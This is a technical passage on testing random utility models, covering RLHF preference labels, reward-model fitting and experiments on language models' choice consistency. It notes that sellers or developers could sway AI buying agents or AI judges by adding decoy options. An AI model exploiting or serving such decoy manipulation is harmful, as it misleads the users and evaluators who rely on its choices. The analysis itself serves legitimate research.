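### Why passing is weak evidence of rationality

The economists Efe Ok and Gerelt Tserenjigmid warn against treating random utility as a standard of rationality for individuals, because it permits behavior that looks irrational in one person. In the 40/30/30 population, each member had stable preferences, so the majority cycle was not a sign of irrationality. A single person who produced the same frequencies would also pass the test, but she would usually choose a over b, b over c and c over a, which few people would call rational.

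Someone who ignores the options and picks at random also passes. Even always taking the worst option is consistent with random utility. In the lottery experiment, some of the additional trials included a lottery with both the lowest prize and the lowest chance of winning. One participant chose it all 11 times it appeared, and a ranking that puts it first fits these choices perfectly.

Choices shaped by inattention can also pass the test. *Stochastic choice and consideration sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) models a person with fixed preferences who notices each option with a certain probability, whatever else is on the menu. Suppose she prefers b to a and a to the default, and notices b 60% of the time and a 50% of the time. When both are available, she takes b with probability 0.6, a with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the default otherwise. The same behavior fits a random utility model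 that ranks every unnoticed option below the default. An analyst using that model would conclude that she sometimes likes the default best, although she never does.

This probably happened in the experiment with arithmetic. Random utility fit the hardest choices best (p = 0.90), and those data were also consistent with a version of Manzini and Mariotti's model in which preferences differ between people (p = 0.27). The problem appeared only when Aguiar and colleagues required the same preferences to explain the easier choices too.

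A researcher who wants to know whether one person chooses rationally therefore needs further tests. Including options that are plainly worse than others can reveal random or careless choices, and checking weak stochastic transitivity can reveal cycles that random utility allows. Presenting the same menu in an easier format tests whether the person's first choices reflected what she wanted or only what she had noticed.

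## When the test applies to preference labels and reward models

Companies that train chatbots can't easily write down what makes a response good, so they collect comparisons instead. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each response y to a prompt a score r(y), to predict these labels. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the standard method looks for the scores that minimize

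the sum, over all labels, of log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)))).

The developer fits scores that make the labels most likely under a Bradley–Terry model, then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Each preference label is a choice between two options, so we can test whether a set of labels is consistent with a random utility model. But most existing label sets contain too little information for the test to detect a violation.

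### Test the labels, not the fitted model

A fitted reward model passes the test by construction. It computes its predictions from one score per response using the logistic formula, which makes it a logit model, and every logit model is a random utility model. Suppose annotators prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each 75% of the time. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair. These predictions are consistent with random utility, although the labels violate the triangle inequality.

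Training several reward models and counting their votes doesn't help, because the vote shares always pass the test. Each model ranks the responses, so the share of models that prefer a to b is the share of rankings that put a above b. The average of the models' predicted probabilities also passes, because each model's probabilities lie in the random utility polytope, which is convex.

A reward model's accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of its training labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped some of the labels in a public data set before training reward models on it. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

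Some developers instead train a *preference model*, a network that reads both responses and outputs the probability that a person prefers one of them. Its outputs can be inconsistent with a random utility model, but the inconsistency may come from the network's errors, so we have to test the labels to learn about the annotators.

### From one reward to any preferences at all

Four hypotheses about the labels are worth separating.

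| Hypothesis | What refutes it |
|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry reward | Log-odds that don't add up to zero around a cycle |
| One reward with any link function | A violation of strong stochastic transitivity |
| A population of rewards (random utility) | A violated triangle inequality or, with six or more responses, one of many further inequalities |
| Unrestricted pairwise preferences | Nothing |

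Under Bradley–Terry, if p is the probability of preferring y to y′, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)) equal the difference in scores r(y) − r(y′). The log-odds around a cycle from a to b to c and back to a sum to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

A more general model sets p(y over y′) = F(r(y) − r(y′)), where the *link function* F can be any increasing function with F(−t) = 1 − F(t). For any such F, the probabilities satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if annotators prefer a to b and b to c at least half the time, they prefer a to c at least as often as they prefer a to b, and at least as often as they prefer b to c. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) provides tests for this kind of model, including versions for data in which few pairs have been compared, and reports substantial intransitivity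 in real data. If these tests reject the model, that rules out a single reward but not a population of rewards.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses "random utility model" only for models that give each alternative one score plus independent noise, and therefore treats strong stochastic transitivity as a consequence of random utility. In the broader sense of the term, a random utility model is any distribution over rankings, and it does not have to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

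The table shows how the hypotheses apply to some probabilities for three responses.

| a over b | b over c | a over c | One Bradley–Terry reward | One reward, any link | No majority cycle | Population of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | No | No | Yes | No |
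| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | No | No | No | No |

The third row is Clithero's snack data. The fourth and fifth rows come from *Is Complexity the Problem?*, which uses them to show that a population of consistent choosers can produce majority cycles, and that choice frequencies can be free of majority cycles without coming from such a population.

A model with a single reward is usually a special case of a model with a population of rewards, as with the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. With up to five responses, every other link function also gives probabilities consistent with a random utility model, because strong stochastic transitivity implies all the triangle inequalities, and these are sufficient for consistency with that few responses.

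With seven responses, this can fail. Suppose the responses have scores 1 to 7. Annotators always prefer the higher score if the gap is at least 3, and otherwise toss a coin, separately for each pair. If a population of rankings produced these labels, every ranking in it would put response 4 above response 1, so none could have both 1 above 3 and 3 above 4. Since each of those two orderings has probability 1/2, every ranking must have exactly one of them, which puts 3 either above both 1 and 4 or below both. By the same argument, 3 is either above both 1 and 5 or below both, so 3 can't lie between 4 and 5. Similar steps show that 4 can't lie between 3 and 5, and 5 can't lie between 3 and 4. But one of the three must be in the middle, so no population of rankings can produce these labels. Letting the link function rise very slightly where it is flat doesn't change this, because points close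 enough to these probabilities are also outside the polytope.

### The two-thirds cycle

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁, each with probability 2/3. The log-odds are log 2 for each pair and add up to 3 log 2 around the cycle instead of zero, so no Bradley–Terry reward fits. Changing the link function doesn't help, because the scores would still have to satisfy r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁).

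Suppose y₁ is chosen over y₂, y₂ over y₃, and y₃ over y₁, each with probability 2/3. A population split equally among three rankings fits these probabilities exactly: y₁ > y₂ > y₃, y₂ > y₃ > y₁, and y₃ > y₁ > y₂. Two of the three groups hold each preference in the cycle. The probabilities sum to 2, which is the limit set by the triangle condition. If each rises to 3/4, the sum is 9/4 and no population of rewards fits.

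Dong and colleagues call labels "rationalizable" only if a single reward fits them, so the 2/3 cycle is not rationalizable in their sense. They also assume that every annotator's choices contain some noise, which gives every ranking a positive probability. The pooled labels can then get arbitrarily close to the 2/3 cycle but cannot reach it.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can, for every pair of responses, give the higher score to the one most people prefer if and only if there is no majority cycle. The reward doesn't have to reproduce the size of the majority, so labels can meet this condition and still be far from any Bradley–Terry model. The theorem assumes that no pair splits evenly.

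This result is compatible with random utility. Liu and colleagues assume that every annotator has a strict ranking, so a population of rewards fits all their examples, including their main example of a cycle, which uses the same three equal groups. They show that with three responses, about 6% of all possible population shares produce a cycle. If each annotator draws a ranking at random, with no response too strongly favored, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. These results give reason to doubt that one reward can represent everyone, but they don't show that any annotator is inconsistent.

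An analyst who wants evidence for a reward in the sense of Liu and colleagues needs a test that can confirm transitivity. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) provides one whose null hypothesis is that transitivity is violated. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that majorities don't form cycles, but it isn't evidence for random utility, as the fourth row of the table shows.

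### What the labels must look like

*Repeated labels.* *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) reports that a typical response in a reward-modeling data set appears in only one comparison. N responses then give only N/2 labels, which cannot form a cycle and so cannot contradict random utility. To test the responses to a single prompt, the analyst needs many labels for each pair. By the earlier power calculation, detecting a cycle takes about 56 labels per pair if the majorities are 75% and about 390 if they are 70%.

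With only one label per pair, a much weaker test is possible if the data contain many sets of three responses and a different, randomly chosen annotator labels each pair. Under random utility, the three labels in a set form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, with probability at most 1/3. The probability reaches 1/3 when each of those three preferences has probability 2/3. If clearly more than a third of all the sets are cyclic, random utility fails for some of them, even if preferences differ from prompt to prompt. But labels chosen by coin toss form a cycle only a quarter of the time, so this test can detect only extreme violations.

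*Individual votes.* Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace several annotators' votes with the majority's choice, which discards the choice frequencies that the test needs. In the 2/3 cycle, the majority labels would show a beating b, b beating c and c beating a every time. The triangle sum would be 3, and the analyst would wrongly reject random utility.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a description of OpenAI's procedure, in which annotators rank four to nine responses to a prompt and the developer turns each ranking into pairwise labels. If all the annotators rank the same responses, these labels pass the test whatever the rankings are.

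Recording only the best response in a slate and counting it as beating all the others is even less informative. In the 40/30/30 population, 40% choose a from the full menu, 30% choose b and 30% choose c. The converted labels would show a beating b in 4/7 (57%) of the cases where either wins, and b and c splitting evenly, although 70% of the population prefer a to b and 70% prefer b to c. A Bradley–Terry model always fits labels converted from a single slate, with scores equal to the logarithms of the shares. Slates are useful if annotators also choose from smaller sets of the same responses, because the analyst can then check regularity and the Block–Marschak inequalities.

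*The same annotators must label every pair.* If different groups label different pairs, the combined labels can form a cycle that exists in none of the groups, as in the example of the three cities. The three responses in a triangle inequality must also answer the same prompt.

The analyst can also treat language models as the alternatives and pool over prompts. Sun and colleagues describe an arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or about 200 per pair on average. The analyst then treats each combination of a user and a prompt as a separate person with a ranking of the models' responses. This works only if the mix of users and prompts is the same for every pair of models. Even then, pooling can hide violations that occur on particular prompts.

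The test needs a sensible treatment of ties, because the treatment can change the result. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes a population of three types of people, each with a firm preference on only one pair of responses. Suppose the types are equally common and prefer a to b, b to c and c to a respectively. If the analyst discards the ties, every remaining label agrees with the cycle, so the triangle sum is 3 and random utility does not fit. If each tie instead counts as half a vote for each response, every probability in the cycle is 2/3 and random utility fits.

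Counting a tie as half a vote for each response never creates a violation with up to five responses, if each annotator has one reward function and reports a tie whenever the difference in reward falls below a fixed threshold. With seven responses it can, as the example with scores 1 to 7 shows. Forcing annotators to choose doesn't solve this problem if they toss a coin whenever they can't tell two responses apart.

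*Consistent elicitation.* Wu had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot responses and explain their choices. On some trials, the page that asked for the explanation showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, which suggests that many labels don't express firm preferences. Random utility doesn't require firm preferences, but the instructions, layout and order of the responses must not favor a response in some pairs and not in others.

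Careless labels also make the test easier to pass. If annotators mark the wrong response with probability e, the distance of the triangle sum from 1.5 is multiplied by 1 − 2e. A cycle of 75% majorities no longer violates the inequality once a sixth of the labels are wrong.

No one seems to have published a test of random utility on the human labels used to train reward models. The closest is *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tests the choices of language models against all 5,040 rankings of seven moral principles. None of the label sets described above clearly meets every condition, though arena data come closest on the number of labels. An experimenter could fill this gap with only 20,000 labels, by collecting five responses to each of 20 prompts and 100 labels for each of the ten pairs of responses. The triangle inequalities would then give a complete test for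 each prompt.

### How a representation merges responses

In a reward model, a language model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and a small final component turns the embedding into a reward. Two responses with the same embedding always get the same reward, even if annotators clearly prefer one of them.

Dong and colleagues study how this affects the *excess loss*, which is how much worse the reward model predicts labels than someone who knows the true probabilities. They prove that

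excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss comes from merging responses that annotators distinguish. To calculate it, we replace each pair's true probability with the average over all pairs that have the same embeddings in the reward model. The agreement cost measures how far a single reward is from matching these averages.

In the 2/3 cycle, suppose the embedding merges y₁ and y₃. Annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability 2/3 and y₃ to y₂ with probability 1/3, so the merged response beats y₂ half the time. Equal rewards match this exactly, so the agreement cost is zero, and the embedding loss is about 0.057 nats per comparison. If the embedding instead separates all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the best rewards are still equal, so the agreement cost is about 0.057 nats.

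Dong and colleagues measured both terms on simulated preferences and on three real data sets: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). As they increased the embedding dimension, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, which they take as evidence that a richer representation can make a reward model worse.

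The shift from one term to the other is convincing, but the rise in the total needs another explanation. If a richer embedding preserves every distinction made by a coarser one, as their theory assumes, a reward built on it can match any reward built on the coarser one. The lowest achievable loss therefore can't increase. A higher total must come from how the rewards were fitted or from restrictions on them. With new prompts, a richer embedding might also lead to overfitting, but that is a separate problem from cycles.

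The joke and sushi data also show why a single reward's poor agreement with pairwise labels is not evidence against random utility. Dong and colleagues built the labels from each person's own ratings or rankings. If everyone judged the same items, a population of rewards automatically fits these labels, apart from ties, however badly a single reward fits them.

Grouping similar responses before testing may hide a violation by averaging the choice frequencies. If y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁, each 75% of the time, then merging y₁ and y₃ produces a response that beats y₂ half the time, and the violation disappears.

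### What a pass does not justify

Even when preference labels pass the test, they don't identify the distribution of rewards across people or show how strongly people prefer one response to another, so we can't tell from them which response is best on average. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which the first of two responses is better by 1 unit of utility for 70% of people and worse by M units for the other 30%. With M = 10 and logistic noise, people choose the first response 51% of the time, so a reward model fitted to their choices scores it higher. But its average advantage is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so people are better off on average with the second.

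Aouad and colleagues avoid this error by assuming that individual utilities vary symmetrically around their average. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so their method learns a reward from which response the majority prefers in each pair. In simulations with artificial users modeled on real people, whose preferences need not be symmetric, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The symmetry assumption can be tested on the labels because it rules out majority cycles, including the 2/3 cycle, which passes the test for random utility.

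Another option is to collect more comparisons from each annotator. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator is not enough to identify the distribution of types, but that two can be enough under some conditions on the form of people's preferences.

A population of rewards also doesn't determine how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues explain that when each response has its own free score and labels are unlimited, the standard method ranks responses by their *Borda score*, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. In the 40/30/30 population, the Borda scores are 55% for a, 50% for b and 45% for c. The fitted reward therefore ranks a above c, although 60% of people prefer c to a.

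The result depends on which responses the developer samples. Suppose the sample also includes a paraphrase of c that everyone likes as much as c. Now b beats a random other response 57% of the time, while a does so only 50% of the time, so b gets the highest reward, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but its results depend on how the developer measures similarity.

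Real reward models can do worse, because they can't give each response its own score. Suppose the reward must be a constant times the word count, and everyone ranks a 110-word response first, a 100-word response second and a 200-word response third. To put the 200-word response last, the fitted constant must be negative, so the reward ranks the 100-word response above the 110-word one, although every annotator prefers the 110-word one. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a wide class of methods for fitting linear rewards can violate unanimity in this way. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, adds that the standard method can also fail to reproduce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when a reward function could produce that ranking. She describes an alternative that satisfies both requirements.

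Xiao and colleagues reply that the standard method does better under realistic conditions. If each pair has exactly one label and each response has a free score, the fitted reward recovers any ranking that agrees with all the labels, and it ranks first any response that wins all its comparisons. When pairs have several labels, they recommend replacing those labels with the majority's choice, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. This is a good defense of the method if the aim is to respect the recorded majorities, but with one label per pair, the "majority" is a single annotator. The defense also doesn't apply directly to rewards restricted to a few features. In the 40/30/30 population, each response wins one majority contest, so the recommended method gives all three the same reward.

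*Nash learning from human feedback* does not require choosing a single reward. Munos and colleagues train a preference model and then look for a policy, meaning a rule for producing responses, that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the 40/30/30 population, this policy produces a 40% of the time, b 20% and c 40%. It wins exactly half its comparisons, on average, against any fixed response.

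Nash learning can use any pairwise preferences, including a cycle of 75% majorities, which fails the test, so the labels don't need to pass. Passing isn't a reason to prefer a reward model either, because a cycle of 2/3 majorities passes and no single reward function can represent a cycle.

Nash learning can still ignore large minorities. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the Nash policy always produces that response. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, consider chatbots that offer k responses and let the user pick. They show that some policy guarantees a probability of k/(k + 1), or 75% for three responses, that the user prefers at least one of them to a rival's single response. They also show that no policy can guarantee more. Responses drawn from a Nash policy may all be the same, so drawing more of them may still guarantee barely more than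 50%.

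## Testing the choices of language models

An experimenter can offer a language model any menu thousands of times, which produces data that human preference labels usually don't provide. Starting a new session for each choice ensures that the model doesn't remember its earlier answers. Choices from the same menu are then independent, as the usual formulas for sampling error require. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that consistency can be tested without correct answers to compare the choices with. The huge number of possible choice problems limits such tests on people, but it may be an advantage with models, whose choices are easy to collect.

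The results matter most when people let models choose for them. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents buy on behalf of users and their choices add up to market demand. If adding a product to the menu can make an agent more likely to buy one already on it, a seller could raise that product's sales by listing a decoy next to it. If a model that judges chatbot responses has the same weakness, a developer could make it more likely to pick one response by entering a bad one beside it.

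### The watch experiment

Chang and colleagues tested two models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on choices among 18 Apple Watches. They told the model that it was buying one watch for itself, listed the watches with their features and prices, and asked for the number of its choice. They did not allow refusals, ties or requests for more information. The 8,807 menus included all 153 pairs, all 816 triples and a 3% sample of the menus of each larger size. Each model chose 2,000 times from each menu, or about 17.6 million times in total, with the watches in random order each time.

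| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| p-value for random utility | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Distance from random utility | 13.39 | 7.22 |
| 95% confidence interval | 11.94 to 14.84 | 5.45 to 8.99 |
| Average distance per menu (root mean square) | 0.143 | 0.077 |

The test rejected random utility for both models. With this many choices, even a tiny violation would be statistically significant, so the size of the violation is more informative than the p-value.

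Sampling error explains very little of the distances. If the true choice probabilities fit a random utility model, the observed distance can't exceed the length of the sampling error. The expected square of that length is a sum over menus, in which each menu contributes the probability that two answers to it differ, divided by 2,000. With 8,807 menus, the sum is at most 4.4. The distances in the table are not squared, so they should be compared with the square root of this bound, about 2.1. The half-widths of the confidence intervals, 1.45 for Luna and 1.77 for DeepSeek, are bootstrap estimates of how long the sampling error could be. Luna's distance is about nine times its half-width, and DeepSeek's is about four times.

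We can judge the size of the violations by spreading the squared distance evenly over the menus, which gives the last row of the table. Luna's figure is what we would see if 10% of the choices in every menu had gone to a different watch from the one that the nearest random utility model predicts. For DeepSeek, it is 5%. A cycle among three alternatives would have the same average distance per menu as Luna's choices if its majorities were 77%, and the same as DeepSeek's if they were 72%. A random utility model allows majorities of at most 67% in such a cycle. These violations are substantial, although a random utility model still predicts most of the choices.

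Chang and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek departs less from random utility than Luna does. The two confidence intervals don't overlap, so the difference is significant at the 10% level. But DeepSeek also answered more randomly. The half-widths of the intervals imply that two answers to the same menu differed about 71% of the time for DeepSeek and 48% for Luna. Randomness brings choice frequencies closer to a random utility model. If Luna picked a watch at random half the time and otherwise chose as before, its distance would fall by at least half. DeepSeek's smaller distance may therefore not mean that its preferences are more coherent.

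The published results give the overall distances but not which inequalities fail. As a first check, an analyst with all the pairs and triples could easily test regularity directly, using 4,896 comparisons to check whether a watch's share rises when a third watch is added to a pair. The failures could also come from inattention to watches far down a long list, which sorting the answers by list position would reveal.

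### Why token sampling does not guarantee a pass

A language model writes text in units called *tokens*. It computes a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token and draws one with probability proportional to exp(score / temperature), where the *temperature* is a setting that controls how random the draw is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that this is a random utility model, because it is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by the temperature, to every score and taking the token with the highest total. If a language model answers with a single label such as A or B, its choice therefore follows a logit model, so one might expect it to pass the test automatically.

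The argument holds only within one prompt. The menu is part of the prompt, so changing it can change every score. Suppose a and b both score 0 when they are the only options, so that each gets half the choices. Adding c changes the scores to 1 for a, 0 for b and −3 for c. At temperature 1, this raises a's share of the choices from 50% to 72%, which violates regularity even though the model followed the logit formula exactly both times.

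An experimenter can also make a model pass the test by accident. If the prompt always lists every option and the program only blocks some of the labels, the scores are the same for every "menu", and the choice probabilities satisfy the logit formula by construction. A real test requires prompts that list only the options on each menu.

### Position and dominated options

Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the scores are consistent across prompts. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. Seven models have downloadable weights, and five are proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. None is among the strongest current models. Each model answered with one token, without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster read the open models' scores directly and estimated most of the proprietary models' choice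 probabilities by asking each question 20 to 50 times.

| Menus | What a consistent chooser would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same portfolio under both labels | Pick each label half the time | In nine of the twelve models, one label got over 95% of choices on average |
| Two portfolios, one with a higher return and less risk | Prefer that one | All twelve did |
| Three pairs from three portfolios | Avoid majority cycles | 86% to 100% of the testable sets passed |
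| A pair, then the same pair with a third portfolio worse than both | Keep the same odds within the pair | The odds changed in every model |

Buchanan and Foster see no economic cost in the first result, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But a bonus for position also matters when two different options are nearly equal in value, as competing products often are. The requirement in the second result is weak, because a model that picked the worse portfolio 40% of the time would still meet it.

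The last result varied most. Llama 3.1 8B's average score corresponds to a change in the odds of about 17%, and Gemma 4 31B's to a change by a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the same sensitivity to position causes these changes, but the scores for the two problems have a correlation of only about 0.24 across the twelve models.

A change in the odds violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it rules out a logit model with fixed scores. It doesn't by itself rule out random utility, as the example of the pony and the bicycles showed. To test random utility, we need the share of each portfolio. If the added portfolio gets 2% of the choices, neither of the other two shares may rise, and neither may fall by more than 2 points. If the language model never picks the added portfolio, random utility allows no change in the other two shares.

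Small changes in the shares can also produce large changes in the odds. If one portfolio falls from 99.9% to 98.5% and the other rises from 0.1% to 1.5%, the odds change by a factor of 15, but the violation of regularity is only 1.4 percentage points.

### What other consistency checks leave untested

Some studies have found models to be highly consistent, partly because their tests were less demanding. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They fitted a single utility scale to each model's choices in each of four domains. On average, the scales correctly predicted 94% of choices they had not been fitted to, and the choices also passed transitivity checks.

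Choices between pairs can't reveal a violation of regularity, so this result doesn't conflict with the watch experiment. Predicting which outcome a model will choose also doesn't show that its choice frequencies fit a random utility model. If a model chooses a over b and b over c 90% of the time each, but a over c only 60% of the time, a single scale predicts every majority choice, yet the frequencies violate the triangle inequality.

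A utility scale that fits a model's choices well may still not describe what the model will work for. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of work won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat work done for a low-ranked one in 51% of comparisons, no better than chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to do its best, its work won 77% of the time.

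*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested whether language models satisfy the axioms of expected utility and found that they did so more often when they reasoned before answering. One of these axioms is called independence, but it concerns mixing each of two lotteries with a third, not adding options to a menu.

Andrews describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods with almost perfect consistency. He notes that more goods and budgets would make the test more demanding. Such tests check whether one fixed utility function explains all the choices. A chooser who draws a new preference ranking for each choice could fail them and still fit a random utility model.

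### Practical choices

Whether a model passes the test can depend on the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, each with probability 75%. At temperature 2, the same scores give probabilities of 63%, and the triangle sum falls from 2.25 to 1.90, so the model passes. Lower temperatures often make violations larger, but a temperature of zero can hide them, because the model then always picks the option with the higher score. The probabilities of 90%, 90% and 60% in the earlier example would all become 100%, which fits the ranking a, b, c.

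The experimenter should therefore test the model at the temperature people will use, and report it. Chang and colleagues don't give the temperature in their account of the watch experiment. Buchanan and Foster used a temperature of 1 and kept every token available. Many systems drop the least likely tokens before sampling, which changes the choice probabilities.

Randomizing the order of the options is necessary, but it doesn't remove the effect of position from the choice frequencies. Suppose *a* scores 1 point more than *b*, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 4 points. At temperature 1, the model picks *a* 99% of the time when *a* is first and 5% of the time when it is second, or 52% on average. Buchanan and Foster average the difference in scores over both orders, which cancels the bonus and gives 73%. The 52% describes what users will get if the order is random, and the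 73% estimates the underlying preference. Strong position effects can hide violations because they pull the frequencies toward an even split. If the scores are available, the experimenter should report both figures.

Labels seem to matter less. Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they replaced A and B with randomly chosen tokens. An analyst who reads the scores directly must combine those of all tokens that stand for the same label, such as "A" with and without a space before it. Numeric labels need extra care because some models write 12 as two tokens, and the first is also the label of option 1.

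A model that reasons before answering should count as a different chooser from the same model without reasoning, and the test should use the mode that people will use. With reasoning, the score of the final answer depends on the text the model has written before it. That text varies between runs, so the experimenter has to sample complete answers.

Invalid answers can also distort the result. Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens that were not on the menu. Suppose a model picks a 45% of the time and b 45%, and refuses 10% of the time. After the experimenter adds c, it picks a 44% of the time, b 16% and c never, and refuses 40% of the time. If we discard the refusals, the share of a seems to rise from 50% to 73%. If we instead count refusal as an alternative on every menu, the share of a falls slightly, and the violation is the rise in refusals from 10% to 40%. Forbidding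 refusals, as in the watch experiment, avoids this problem but doesn't show how an agent that is free to buy nothing would behave.

Only the list of options should change from one menu to the next. Rewording Buchanan and Foster's prompt moved one model's score for independence of irrelevant alternatives from 0.32 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 means the odds don't change. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role throughout a batch of questions, because choices made in different roles need not agree. The model version should also stay fixed, since an update during the experiment would have the same effect as a change in a person's tastes.

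An experimenter who wants to find the cause of a violation may learn more from fewer options. Five options have 26 menus, so collecting 2,000 choices from each takes only 52,000 queries. With data from every menu, the experimenter can calculate every Block–Marschak polynomial. Each choice frequency has a standard error of at most about 1.1 percentage points. The polynomial for a pair combines eight such frequencies, so its standard error can reach about 3 points. With errors of this size, the experimenter can still identify the options and menus responsible for a violation as large as those in the watch experiment, if the violation is concentrated in a few of them.
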